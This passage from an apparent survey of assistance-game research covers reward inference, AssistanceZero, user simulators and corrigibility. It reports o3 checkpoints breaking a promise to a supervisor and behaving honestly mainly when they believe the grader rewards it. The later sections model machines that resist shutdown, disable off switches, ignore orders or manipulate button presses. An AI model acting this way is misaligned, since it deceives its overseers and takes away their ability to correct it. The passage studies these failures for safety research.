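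Milli and Dragan prove that the same ordering holds in every game where the players share a payoff. From best to worst, with ties possible, the pairs are:

1. a pedagogic person and a pragmatic machine
2. a pedagogic person and a literal machine
3. a literal person and a literal machine
4. a literal person and a pragmatic machine

A machine that wrongly expects the person to teach never does better than one that wrongly expects no teaching. This follows from three comparisons. When the person is pedagogic, a pragmatic machine (one that expects teaching) does at least as well as a literal machine (one that doesn't), because pragmatic play is the best reply to a pedagogic person. When the machine is literal, pedagogic play by the person is by definition at least as good as literal play. When the person is literal, a literal machine does at least as well as a pragmatic one, because literal play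 is the best reply to a literal person.

They then used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved across grids with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe or cost two points, so there were eight possible reward functions. In half of the study, participants were told only to score points. In the other half, they were told that a learner would watch their path and that they would also be paid for the learner's points. Participants who were told about the learner often visited several safe colours or looped over safe tiles.

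As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic machine did worse with people who weren't asked to teach than the literal machine did with people who were. But even when people were trying to teach, the literal machine inferred the reward slightly more accurately than the pragmatic one, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. The pragmatic machine did better with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly.

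Part of the explanation is that people teach inconsistently. The pedagogic model described only 70% of the would-be teachers better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pragmatic machine's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal machine's hardly changed. The pragmatic machine was still more accurate, so real people must also have differed from the model in other ways.

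Giving the machine a mixture of the two models predicted people's actions much better but didn't improve its inferences. Milli and Dragan use a small example to show that a better predictor can be worse for inference. Suppose three people with theta-1 respond with two nods and a shrug, and six people with theta-2 respond with two shrugs and four frowns. A model that predicts that a third of each group shrugs is correct. But if the machine starts with an even prior, it still considers theta-1 and theta-2 equally likely after seeing a shrug. A model that wrongly predicts that two thirds of the theta-2 group shrugs gives theta-2 a probability of two thirds after a shrug, which matches the data, since two of the three shrugs came from that group. The false model does better only because its error cancels the prior's error of treating the two groups as equally common.

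Milli and Dragan suggest making machines easier to teach instead of designing them to assume that people are teaching them. People may be able to learn how to instruct a simple machine that interprets their actions literally.

### A belief the person cannot correct

In July 2026, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac replied in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that literal machines have a serious weakness of their own. In their example, a person and a machine take turns building a shape from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player will add one more. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants the wide shape, but the machine initially gives it a probability of only b.

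The person puts a block at the side. Someone who wanted the wide shape would be certain to do this, while someone who wanted the tall shape could place either block first and would do it half the time. By Bayes' rule, a literal machine's new belief in the wide shape is

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

Even a perfectly rational person can't raise the machine's belief above this value with this move, and a less reliable person would provide weaker evidence. If b is below 1/3, this value is below 1/2, so the machine still considers the tall shape more likely and puts the last block on top. Starting with a block on top is no better, because the machine then becomes sure of the tall shape and completes it with a block at the side, so the person gets the wrong shape either way.

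Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this a failure of corrigibility, a machine's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off. Their example covers only corrections that a person makes through ordinary moves in the task, and a shutdown command raises further questions.

A pragmatic machine can escape the ceiling by working out what a person would do if they were trying to guide a literal machine. Take a b of 0.2, with a score of 1 for each correctly placed block and −1 for each wrong one. Assume also that the imagined literal machine sometimes picks the worse action, with a beta of 1. The person can then expect these scores:

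| The person's block | If they want the wide shape | If they want the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| At the side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| On top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the tall shape now prefers to start on top, because this makes the imagined machine certain of the goal. A block at the side therefore signals the wide shape, and if the person is fully rational, the pragmatic machine becomes certain of it. The signal depends on the imagined machine's occasional mistakes. If it always chose what it believed to be best, a person who wanted the tall shape would score 2 with either move, so would have no reason to prefer one.

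The person also has to be reliable. In this example, if the person's own beta is 5, a block at the side raises the pragmatic machine's belief in the wide shape to 0.71, which is enough for it to build that shape. With a beta of 1, the belief rises only to 0.31, and the machine still builds the tall shape.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible strategies if two conditions hold. First, every goal must have its own signal, so that no action is the pedagogic person's best choice for two different goals. Second, the team must do as well as it would if the machine had known the goal from the start. Their algorithm checks both conditions and takes no longer than planning for known goals. The office supplies example meets neither condition, since three possible demonstrations can't distinguish every value of theta, and teaching lowers the reward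 by 0.02 when theta is 0.49. They leave cases where signals only partly identify a goal to later work, and their evidence so far is a computed example without human participants.

They also answer Milli and Dragan directly, arguing that pragmatic machines respond more to what people do and so give them more control, even if the model of the person is inaccurate. The blocks show when this helps. Suppose the person wants the wide shape 20% of the time, the machine knows this, and everyone is fully rational. The team then builds the right shape this often:

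| | Literal machine | Pragmatic machine |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic person | 80% | 100% |
| Literal person | 80% | 60% |

This is Milli and Dragan's ordering. The pragmatic machine fails with literal people because half of those who want the tall shape start at the side, and it treats that start as a signal for the wide shape. But their proof requires the machine to play the best reply to the person it expects, which it can't do if it is wrong about how common each goal is. Suppose the machine is still set to expect the wide shape 20% of the time, but the person wants it half the time. The literal machine always builds the tall shape and is right 50% of the time. The pragmatic machine is right 75% of the time, even with people who aren't teaching.

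## Can assistance games be solved outside toy problems?

A useful assistant faces far more possible goals than a few recipes or block shapes, and this creates two obstacles. The machine has to plan over its beliefs, because what it does now affects what it will know later. It also needs a model of the person that predicts how they will respond to its actions. If that model is bad, even a perfect planner would find the best way to help the modeled person rather than the real one.

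### Exact methods

Turning the game into a POMDP makes exact planning possible, but the imaginary coordinator must consider a huge number of combinations at each step, most of which include rules that no sensible person would follow. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues showed how to skip those rules. Their planner works backwards from the end of the task, so at each step it already has the machine's later response to anything the person might do. The person knows theta, so the planner can compute the person's best action for each theta directly. It then has to search only the machine's actions, and the resulting policy is still optimal. The method also works for an imperfect person if their choice probabilities depend on the long-run values of the actions, as in Boltzmann rationality.

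In a cooking task with two ingredients, the old method took 4.4 seconds with two possible recipes and 395 seconds with three, and ran out of memory with four. The new one handled six recipes in 0.3 seconds. With three ingredients, the old method had not finished after two hours, while the new one took five seconds. Approximate versions handled games with up to seven ingredients, including one game with about 10 billion states. But the machine still had only a handful of recipes to choose between. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac think planning over beliefs is still generally too slow for a machine to do while working with someone.

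### A building game with 10^400 goals

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues tackled a much larger game in *AssistanceZero* (2025). A person and a machine build a house together in a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players place and break cubic blocks. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each holding one of ten types of block, including air. Only the person can see the blueprint of the house, which is theta in this game. There are over 10^400 possible blueprints, compared with fewer than 20 goals in earlier work. The team gains 1 whenever either player correctly places or breaks a block, and loses 1 for each mistake.

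The blueprints come from houses that people designed, so they follow patterns the machine can learn. Some kinds of help also require little knowledge of theta. For instance, the machine can dig out the foundation once the person has outlined it, though adding the final decorations requires knowing much more about theta.

Laidlaw and colleagues fixed a model of the person and looked for the machine's best response to it. This is easier than solving the full game, in which the person would also adapt to the machine, but it means the machine can only learn to interpret teaching behavior that is already in the model.

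They began with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO easily learned to build a house when it knew the blueprint. Without the blueprint, it learned to do almost nothing. It built 0% of the house, and the simulated person took 203 actions with its help, compared with 200 alone.

The researchers blame the noisy reward. Placing a block that has a 60% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, but it loses a point four times out of ten. The reward also depends on what the person is doing at the same time. Early in training, most of the machine's guesses are wrong, so the clearest pattern in the data is that placing and breaking blocks loses points. Rewarding the machine only for its own actions, and adding a training term that encouraged correct placements, raised the share of the house it built to 7%. But a machine rewarded only for its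 own actions is playing a different game, and Laidlaw and colleagues warn that it might learn to keep the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

Their own algorithm separates predicting the goal from acting on the prediction. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible moves. AlphaZero's search requires knowing what each move leads to and how much reward it brings, and in an assistance game both depend on theta. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network that takes the history of the game and has four outputs, or "heads":

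- **Policy:** a probability for each action the machine could take
- **Value:** an estimate of the total future reward
- **Goal:** for each cell, the probability that the blueprint has each type of block there
- **Person:** a probability for each action the person might take next

To choose an action, the machine simulates many ways the game could continue:

1. Pick an action for the machine, favouring those that the policy head rates highly, that have done well in the search, or that the search has rarely tried.
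2. Draw the person's action from the person head's probabilities.
3. Estimate the reward by averaging over the blueprints that the goal head considers possible.
4. Repeat until the search reaches a new situation, then use the value head to estimate the remaining reward.

The machine is more likely to take actions that the search tried more often. Training happens in simulation, so the true blueprint is available afterwards to correct the goal head. The person head learns from the simulated person's actual moves, the value head from the rewards that followed, and the policy head from the results of the search.

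With the same simulated person PPO had worked with, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 200 to 158. After training, it did equally well using only the policy head, without search, so its advantage over PPO didn't come from extra computation during play.

### Which model of the person?

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the person. They recorded five people in 18 building sessions, half of them solo and half with an experienced player's help. Two models were trained to maximise reward without the recordings. One used PPO with added randomness, which approximates Boltzmann rationality, and the other used AlphaZero. Three models were trained by behavioural cloning on the solo sessions, the assisted sessions or both. The last three used piKL, which searches for high reward but starts from a cloned model's probabilities, so its moves stay similar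 to a person's.

The table shows the two reward maximisers and the versions of cloning and piKL trained on all the sessions. Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts what real people did when building alone.

| Model of the person | Cross-entropy | House built after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Behavioural cloning | 1.89 | 17% | 41% |
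| piKL | 1.98 | 44% | 75% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% |

A cross-entropy of 1.89 means the model typically gave a probability of about 15% to the action the person took. The PPO model typically gave it about 1 in 200,000. The reward maximisers built far faster than real people. People can also build a house in many different orders, so a model that puts most of its probability on one efficient order will give almost no probability to a person's next move.

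Cloning predicted individual moves best, but its small errors accumulated, so it built only about half as much as real people in ten minutes. piKL predicted almost as well and built at roughly human speed. When the researchers trained a machine with each model and tested it with all the others, the machines trained with piKL did best overall, and those trained with the reward maximisers did worst.

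### Simulated and real builders

For the main comparison, Laidlaw and colleagues used the piKL model trained on all the sessions. They compared AssistanceZero with two imitators. One, similar to an autocomplete tool, predicted the person's next action without access to the blueprint and acted when it was confident. The other was the same network, fine-tuned on recordings of the experienced player helping.

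| Assistant | Person's actions | House completed | Built by the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | 90.0% | – |
| Autocomplete | 240 | 89.8% | 2% |
| Fine-tuned imitator | 241 | 90.4% | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 92.6% | 26% |

They then recruited 16 people. Each person built one house five times, first for practice and then once alone, once with the fine-tuned imitator, once with AssistanceZero and once with an expert human player. The order varied between participants, who were not told which assistant they had. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the imitator's helpfulness at 1.7, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. After a participant broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, it would break the others.

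The study was small, and the fine-tuned imitator learned from only nine recorded sessions of expert help, although the researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings for it. They didn't compare AssistanceZero with full RLHF, partly because it is hard to judge a single action such as a step to the left. The participants' goals were also unusually clear. The researchers gave each person a complete blueprint, and every block counted equally. The machine had to work out which of 10^400 houses the person was building, but not how much they cared about the roof compared with the windows, or whether they would have preferred a different house.

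### What efficient algorithms can guarantee

AssistanceZero has no guarantee of coming close to the best possible result. In July 2026, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues provided one for a simpler game with T separate rounds. In each round, the person has some theta, which can differ from the last one, and takes an action. The machine sees the action but not theta, and responds. Both then see the reward, which is between 0 and 1. They start without a common language, so they have to learn what the person's actions mean as they play. The researchers measure the pair's regret as

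alpha × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward the pair earned)

With alpha equal to 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, their algorithms keep this regret below a bound that grows roughly as T^(3/4). Over many rounds, the pair's average reward therefore approaches or exceeds about 63% of the best possible average. If the two agree beforehand on a code that lets the person announce a new policy for the machine, the bound grows roughly as the square root of T. Halving the bound on average regret then takes about four times as many rounds, instead of 16 times.

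To see where the 63% comes from, suppose the person has ten buttons, and the machine can assign one of a thousand chores to each. Each chore would satisfy some of the person's possible wishes, and the person presses whichever button gives them what they want. The best assignment is the ten chores that together satisfy the most wishes. There are far too many sets of ten to check, but the machine can keep adding the chore that satisfies the most wishes not yet covered. This always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the maximum. This is known as the maximum coverage problem, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless P = NP.

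Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove a similar limit for learning in assistance games. If an algorithm could guarantee a larger share with reasonable computation and in a reasonable number of rounds, RP would equal NP. NP contains the problems whose solutions are easy to check, and RP contains those that a fast randomised algorithm can solve with a small, one-sided risk of error. Most researchers believe the two classes differ. The limit applies to the worst case, so many practical games could be much easier.

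The guarantee also depends on strong assumptions. The machine sees the reward after every round, which the standard assistance game doesn't allow, so the person in the flat would have to score every cleaning. The person also has to follow an algorithm. Their wishes can change between rounds, but not in response to what the machine has done. The researchers leave long tasks with a single fixed theta, such as building a house, for later work.

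### Coaching

Someone learning a skill may not want a machine to do as much as possible for them. Wang, Gu and colleagues (*AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) trained a machine to coach people in simulated drone racing by blending its commands with theirs. They argue that this is not an assistance game, because the learner's goal is to fly well now, while the coach's goal is for the learner to fly well alone later. But someone who asks for coaching presumably also wants to fly well alone later, and a designer could include that goal in a shared reward.

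Wang and colleagues treat the learner as part of the environment, with a beta that rises as their skill improves. The problem becomes a POMDP in which the main hidden quantity is the learner's skill. PPO was enough to solve it, with access to the true skill level during training. In a study with 33 people, 40 minutes of coaching reduced lap times by 27.9% on average, compared with 11.3% and 6.2% for two other coaching methods.

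### Who plays the person in a chat?

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chat assistants through assistance games in which messages would be the actions and theta would be a written description of a task. One language model would play a person who wants the task done, and another would judge at the end of the conversation whether the assistant had done it. For coding, theta could be a set of tests the program must pass. An assistant trained on whole conversations would have a reason to ask clarifying questions. It would also gain less by fooling the simulated person, because the judge would have the task description.

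Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested a very similar setup, although they don't call it an assistance game. They trained a 3-billion-parameter assistant, small by 2026 standards, in conversations of up to five turns. The simulated user had an aim that was hidden from the assistant, and two language models that were given the aim scored each conversation. In one version, the simulated user was a language model told to role-play a person, which is the usual method. In another, it was the same model fine-tuned on messages that real people had sent to chatbots.

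They then asked 283 people to compare the resulting assistants on writing tasks. The assistant trained with the role-player won 51% of comparisons with the original, untrained assistant, no better than chance. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user won 58% against the original and 57% against the one trained with the role-player.

A developer who tested only with the role-player would have missed this difference. In conversations with the role-player, the judges gave the two trained assistants 88.5 and 88.7 out of 100. In conversations with the fine-tuned user, the assistant trained with the role-player scored 72.9 and the other scored 82.5. Using a larger language model as the role-player didn't significantly improve the assistant, but using a larger fine-tuned user did. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) also found that language models told to act as users imitate people poorly, and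 that assistants do worse with more realistic simulated users.

As in Minecraft, a model fitted to real behaviour produced a better assistant than one that relied on assumptions about how people act. But the fine-tuned user model imitates a large population of chatbot users, so an assistant trained with it practises working out what a typical user wants and may still misread an unusual one.

### Who supplies the reward?

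In an assistance game, the reward comes from the person's true theta. Suh and colleagues had to use judges instead. They note that an assistant can overfit to a judge's biases, so they used different judges to test the assistants on a benchmark of real conversations. The scores for simulated conversations still came from the judges used in training. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) takes the reward from the simulated user instead. Assistants trained this way satisfied more items on task checklists than assistants trained with an external judge, and training took much less computation. However, if the simulated user misrepresents what people want, the error will now affect both the conversation and the score.

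*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains an assistant to increase the person's empowerment, meaning their ability to bring about the changes they want, instead of scoring it against a particular goal. The training requires only existing text. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. They accepted its suggestions more often, and it made 38% fewer suggestions.

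### The person's goal or the grader's approval

The theory of assistance games assumes that the machine maximises the person's reward, but training only selects for behaviour that scores well. This difference matters little in Minecraft, because a program computes the score from the blueprint. In a chat, the score is a judge's opinion, and a network might learn to seek the judge's approval instead of pursuing the person's goal.

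A model's behaviour in training can't show whether it has learned to do what the person wants or what the judge rewards, because both lead to the same answers whenever the judge rewards what the person wants. This is the identifiability problem again, except that the uncertain goals are now the machine's. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) addresses it by changing what a model believes about its grader. The researchers fine-tune two copies of the model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. For one copy, the documents describe a grader that rewards a certain coding style and a company leadership that wants the opposite style. For the other copy, the preferences are reversed. If each copy uses the style its grader rewards, the researchers call the model reward-seeking.

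The documents have to include someone who disagrees with the grader. Otherwise a model might infer that users also like the style the grader rewards, and adopt it for their sake.

The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while their preferences between other parties changed much less. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, also describes a test of honesty in which the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool it needs to complete its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

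| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version was more honest than the earlier one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so it could have looked like the better model on a safety test that it recognised as a test of honesty.

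The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks, and the fine-tuning may have changed more than the models' beliefs. None of these models learned through an assistance game, but the proposal for chat assistants would also use reinforcement learning against a grader. Adding more varied conversations might not solve the problem, because training doesn't favor a network that pursues the person's goal over one that pursues the grader's approval. The two can score equally well when the grader is right about what the person wants, and the network that pursues approval scores higher when the grader is wrong.

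## Does uncertainty about values make a machine accept correction?

If training can produce a machine that pursues the wrong goal, people need to be able to stop it. But almost any goal gives a machine that can plan a reason to stay switched on, even if it has no instinct for self-preservation. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Russell and his colleagues argue that a machine unsure what the person wants would behave differently, because it could learn something from being switched off.

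### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned this idea into a game with a single decision. Suppose the cleaning machine is considering throwing out the papers on the floor. The act is worth U to the person. The person knows U, while the machine has only a probability distribution over it. The machine moves first and has three options:

- **Act at once**, without giving the person a chance to stop it
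- **Propose the act and wait**, so that the person can let it go ahead or switch the machine off
- **Switch itself off**

As in any assistance game, both players receive the same payoff.

| The machine's move | If the person would switch it off | If the person would let it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose and wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Let pi(U) be the probability that the person allows an act worth U. The machine's incentive to wait is then

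Delta = E[pi(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

The first term is the expected value of waiting, and the second is the value of the better alternative. Suppose the act is worth +10 if the papers are rubbish and −10 if they are important, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Acting at once is then worth 6 − 4 = 2. If the person is a perfect judge, waiting is worth 6, because the person allows the act when the papers are rubbish and blocks it when they are important. Delta is therefore 6 − 2 = 4.

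Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is rational, Delta is the smaller of the expected gain from cases where the act is good (6 here) and the expected loss from cases where it is bad (4 here). Neither amount can be negative, so the machine never does better by bypassing the person. Waiting is strictly better whenever the machine gives some probability to both cases, even if it considers one very unlikely.

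The question about noise was worth 0.3 to the cleaning machine for the same reason. Free information can't lower the expected value of a decision, since the machine can ignore it, and the person's answer tells the machine whether U is positive. But the machine has to treat the answer as evidence about U. If lightning tripped the switch half the time, regardless of U, waiting would be worth 1, and the machine would do better to act.

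### A judge who makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a lone toddler to preschool. Offering the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible, because the car's goal is clear and the toddler's decisions are poor evidence about whether the car is driving well.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, work out the value of waiting for a person with any error rate. In the example with the papers, a person who misjudges both kinds of act at a rate e allows a good act with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Waiting is therefore worth

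0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

| Person's error rate | Value of waiting | Value of acting | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 2 | Wait |
| 30% | 3 | 2 | Wait |
| 40% | 2 | 2 | Either |
| 45% | 1.5 | 2 | Act |

When the possible gain and loss are equal and the act is more likely good than bad, the machine should wait only if the person's error rate is below the probability that the act is bad. The kind of error also matters. If the person approves every request out of habit, waiting is worth 2, the same as acting, so the machine has no reason to ask.

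Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume Boltzmann-rational errors instead. They show that if the machine's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean mu and standard deviation sigma,

Delta = sigma² × (average slope of pi) − |mu| × P(the person overrules the machine's best guess)

The first term grows with the machine's uncertainty and with how strongly the person's answer depends on U. The second is what the machine would lose if the person overruled it at random. Large mistakes are very rare in this model, which favours deference when the stakes are high, but real people can be just as wrong about large matters as about small ones. With a beta of 0.1, the modelled person misjudges an act worth 10 or −10 about 27% of the time, but one worth 100 or −100 only about once in 22,000 times.

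The game also treats acting without asking and disabling the switch as the same move. A machine that throws out some papers without asking might still stop when told to, so a negative Delta doesn't necessarily mean it would resist shutdown.

Uncertainty by itself is therefore not enough to make a machine accept correction. The argument also needs these conditions:

- The machine's only aim is to maximise the person's reward.
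- It considers it possible that the act is bad, and likely enough to outweigh the person's mistakes.
- The person has the information needed to judge the act.
- The machine has no better way to find out what the person wants.
- Asking costs little or nothing.

### When the machine has learned enough

Suppose the machine has watched the person for a year and is now 95% sure that the papers are rubbish. Acting is worth 9.5 − 0.5 = 9. Waiting for a person who errs 10% of the time is worth 8.5, so the machine no longer asks.

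If a machine defers to a person because it is uncertain about their values, learning from that person removes both the uncertainty and the reason to defer. This is called the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the argument as a reply by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to Russell's group at Berkeley.

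A machine that plans ahead might not even defer at the start, because it could disable the switch, study the person and act later. If studying the person let it judge the papers correctly 95% of the time, this plan would be worth 6 − 0.5 = 5.5, compared with 3 for waiting for a person who errs 30% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their model, in which the machine can learn about U only from the person's decision about the switch. Making the person harder to learn from wouldn't help, because their use of the switch would then also reveal little about what they want.

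Defenders of assistance games can reply that a machine whose confidence is justified is right to stop asking. Out of 100 such proposals, 95 would be good and 5 bad. The person would block 9.5 of the good ones and catch 4.5 of the bad ones, on average, so asking would do more harm than good by the person's own values. (This ignores any value the person places on deciding for themselves.)

The objection therefore matters most when the machine's confidence is not justified. If such acts are really good only 60% of the time, acting is worth 2 and waiting for the same person is worth 5. Compared with acting, always waiting gains 3 if the machine is overconfident in this way and loses 0.5 if it isn't, so waiting is better when the chance of overconfidence is above one in seven. But a machine that had allowed for a one-in-seven chance of overconfidence would have put the probability of a good act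 at 0.9, not 0.95, and acting and waiting would already be worth the same to it. Bayesian reasoning already accounts for any doubt included in the machine's probabilities, so an off switch is most useful against errors that those probabilities leave out.

A designer could make the machine less certain than its evidence justifies. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this strengthened the machine's incentive to wait but made it less useful. It produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty reduced this value more when the machine had more acts to choose from, because a machine that is very uncertain about what the person wants can't identify which act to propose.

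### Errors outside the machine's hypotheses

Astral Codex Ten illustrates the danger with an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It tries to satisfy people's preferences, but it is uncertain only about the colour. If someone told it to stop, it could conclude at most that it had picked the wrong colour.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues made the same point in *Corrigibility* (2015), before the off-switch game existed. They imagine programmers who tell a machine to maximise people's internal satisfaction and expect to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The machine would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would resist being switched off because it could then no longer give people the drugs.

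*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a small programming error can also make a machine ignore a person's instructions. The machine chooses between a safe act worth 1 and a risky act worth 2 − 52 × theta, where theta is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The person knows theta and tells the machine what to do. But there is a 10% chance that the programmers have made a sign error, so that the machine values the risky act at 2 + 52 × theta. If they have, the machine values the risky act at either 2 or 54, both more than 1, and takes it whatever the person says.

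In 5% of cases, the error occurs and theta is 1, so the person loses 50. This lowers the average result by 2.5. The person gains at most 2 in the other cases, so no strategy can make the average positive. Letting the person order a shutdown doesn't help, because the faulty machine treats the order as information about theta, and it would carry on for either value of theta.

Carey then tries several ways to repair the shutdown mechanism.

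| Shutdown mechanism | Best average result for the person |
|---|---|
| The machine decides whether to follow a shutdown order | Below 0 |
| The programmers hard-code it to follow the order | 0.9 |
| Hard-coded, but the machine can avoid situations where the order works | Below 0 |
| As in the previous row, plus a large reward for shutting down | 0, because even a correct machine shuts down |
| As in the previous row, but the reward only replaces what the machine would lose | Above 0 if avoiding the order costs the machine a little, below 0 if it gains a little |

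The theorem about rational people doesn't cover this machine, which assumes that the person sometimes makes mistakes. The machine also assigns zero probability to carrying on being bad, so it calculates that obeying could only lose value. Carey considers such errors in a machine's beliefs realistic, since designers will have to approximate both the prior and the Bayesian updating, and argues that a shutdown button should work even if the rest of the system is badly wrong. Carey proposes a small shutdown module with code that people can verify, in a machine that has no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it. Carey thinks such a machine can feasibly be described within the CIRL framework.

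Even the right hypotheses may not be enough if the machine interprets the person's actions too literally, as the block-building example showed.

### What obedience costs

One simple safeguard against errors in a machine's model is to make the machine obey every order. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) calculate how much this would worsen the outcome. In their setup, the person orders an action at every step, and the machine can follow the order or do something else. They prove that if the machine's model of the person is correct, acting on its average estimate of theta does at least as well as always obeying. The two do equally well only if the person never errs.

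In their simulations, the machine gradually stopped obeying orders unless the ordered action was the best one. The less reliable the person was, the more the machine eventually gained by using its own judgement, but the longer it took to learn.

The result changes when the machine's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose the person tells the cleaning machine not to vacuum while they are out, because the noise frightens the cat. The machine's model includes only the dirt and the noise the person hears. Vacuuming while the person is out is then the best action for every value of theta, so the machine treats the order as a mistake and vacuums anyway.

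In the simulations, machines with missing features were less obedient than they should have been, and some did worse than a machine that always obeyed. Irrelevant extra features made machines more obedient, but the machines still eventually gained as much as possible from their own judgement. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

They also propose a test that a machine can use to detect missing features. It relies on a property of machines that choose the theta under which the person's orders are most probable. Such a machine will follow the first order it receives if any theta would make that order the best action. The test has three steps:

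1. Obey the first few orders (ten in the simulations), whatever they are.
2. For each of these orders, fit theta to that order alone and check whether the machine would have followed it.
3. If it would often have disobeyed, assume that the model is wrong and keep obeying. Otherwise, start acting on the inferred theta.

When features were missing, machines that used this test did better than machines that didn't. When nothing was missing, they did equally well.

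Carey describes an error that the test can't detect. Suppose the person always orders the better of two actions, but the machine can't tell them apart and always performs the worse one. It predicts every order perfectly, so it passes the test and does the wrong thing from then on. If the better action is to shut down, the machine ignores every shutdown order.

Milli and colleagues conclude that machines should eventually decide for themselves which orders to follow, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience. This conclusion depends on how good the machines' models are. An obedient machine gives up some value whenever the person is wrong, but it avoids a possibly much larger loss when its model is wrong.

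### Rewarding a machine for shutting down

Soares and colleagues wanted a machine to accept shutdown even if its goals were wrong. They looked for a utility function, which plays the same part as a reward function here, that meets five requirements:

1. The machine shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent people from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get people to press it.
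4. Any other machines it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

An obvious approach is to reward the machine for its normal goal if nobody presses the shutdown button, and for shutting down if somebody does. Soares and colleagues prove that the machine will use resources to prevent a press if the reward for shutting down is too small, and to cause one if it is too large.

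Suppose the normal task is worth 10, and there is a 30% chance that people will press the button. The machine can hide a fault, which lowers this chance to 10%, or misbehave on purpose, which raises it to 80%. Either manipulation lowers the value of the task by 1.

| Reward for shutting down | Value of behaving normally | Value of hiding the fault | Value of misbehaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 8.1 | 1.8 |
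| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.8 |
| 20 | 13 | 10.1 | 17.8 |

With a reward of 10, the machine gets as much from shutting down as from finishing the task, so it has no reason to give anything up for either kind of manipulation. Soares and colleagues call this indifference. *Utility indifference* describes a version in which the machine calculates the compensation it needs by subtracting the best it could expect after a press from the best it could expect without one. Researchers now consider that version flawed because it subtracts a utility function, which can reward the machine for making things worse as measured by that function.

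One advantage of indifference over uncertainty is that it doesn't require the machine's normal goal to be close to what people want. But an indifferent machine also has no reason to keep the button working. In Carey's last example, a small gain from avoiding the button brought back the original problem. By contrast, a machine that is uncertain about the papers and has a perfect judge would give up anything less than 4 to keep its off switch working.

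Soares and colleagues also considered penalizing the machine for deception and for blocking the button. They objected that the machine would still have an incentive to influence its programmers and would search for ways that the penalties didn't cover. None of their proposals met all five requirements, and they called the problem "wide-open".

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) argues that no single reward function can meet all the requirements for corrigibility in every environment in which the machine can switch itself off or permanently replace its rewards with a larger constant. In an assistance game the machine can't replace its rewards, because nothing it does can change theta, but a trained system might find a way to tamper with them. The paper proposes several separate rewards in strict order of priority, so that the machine considers its task only after it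 has satisfied the safety rewards.

### When the machine knows something the person doesn't

So far, the person has known everything relevant about the act. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where the person and the machine each have some information the other lacks. In its example, a person wants to delete some files and knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The machine has code for the job and knows whether it was written for version 1.0 (legacy code) or version 2.0 (modern code). All four combinations are equally likely.

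| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
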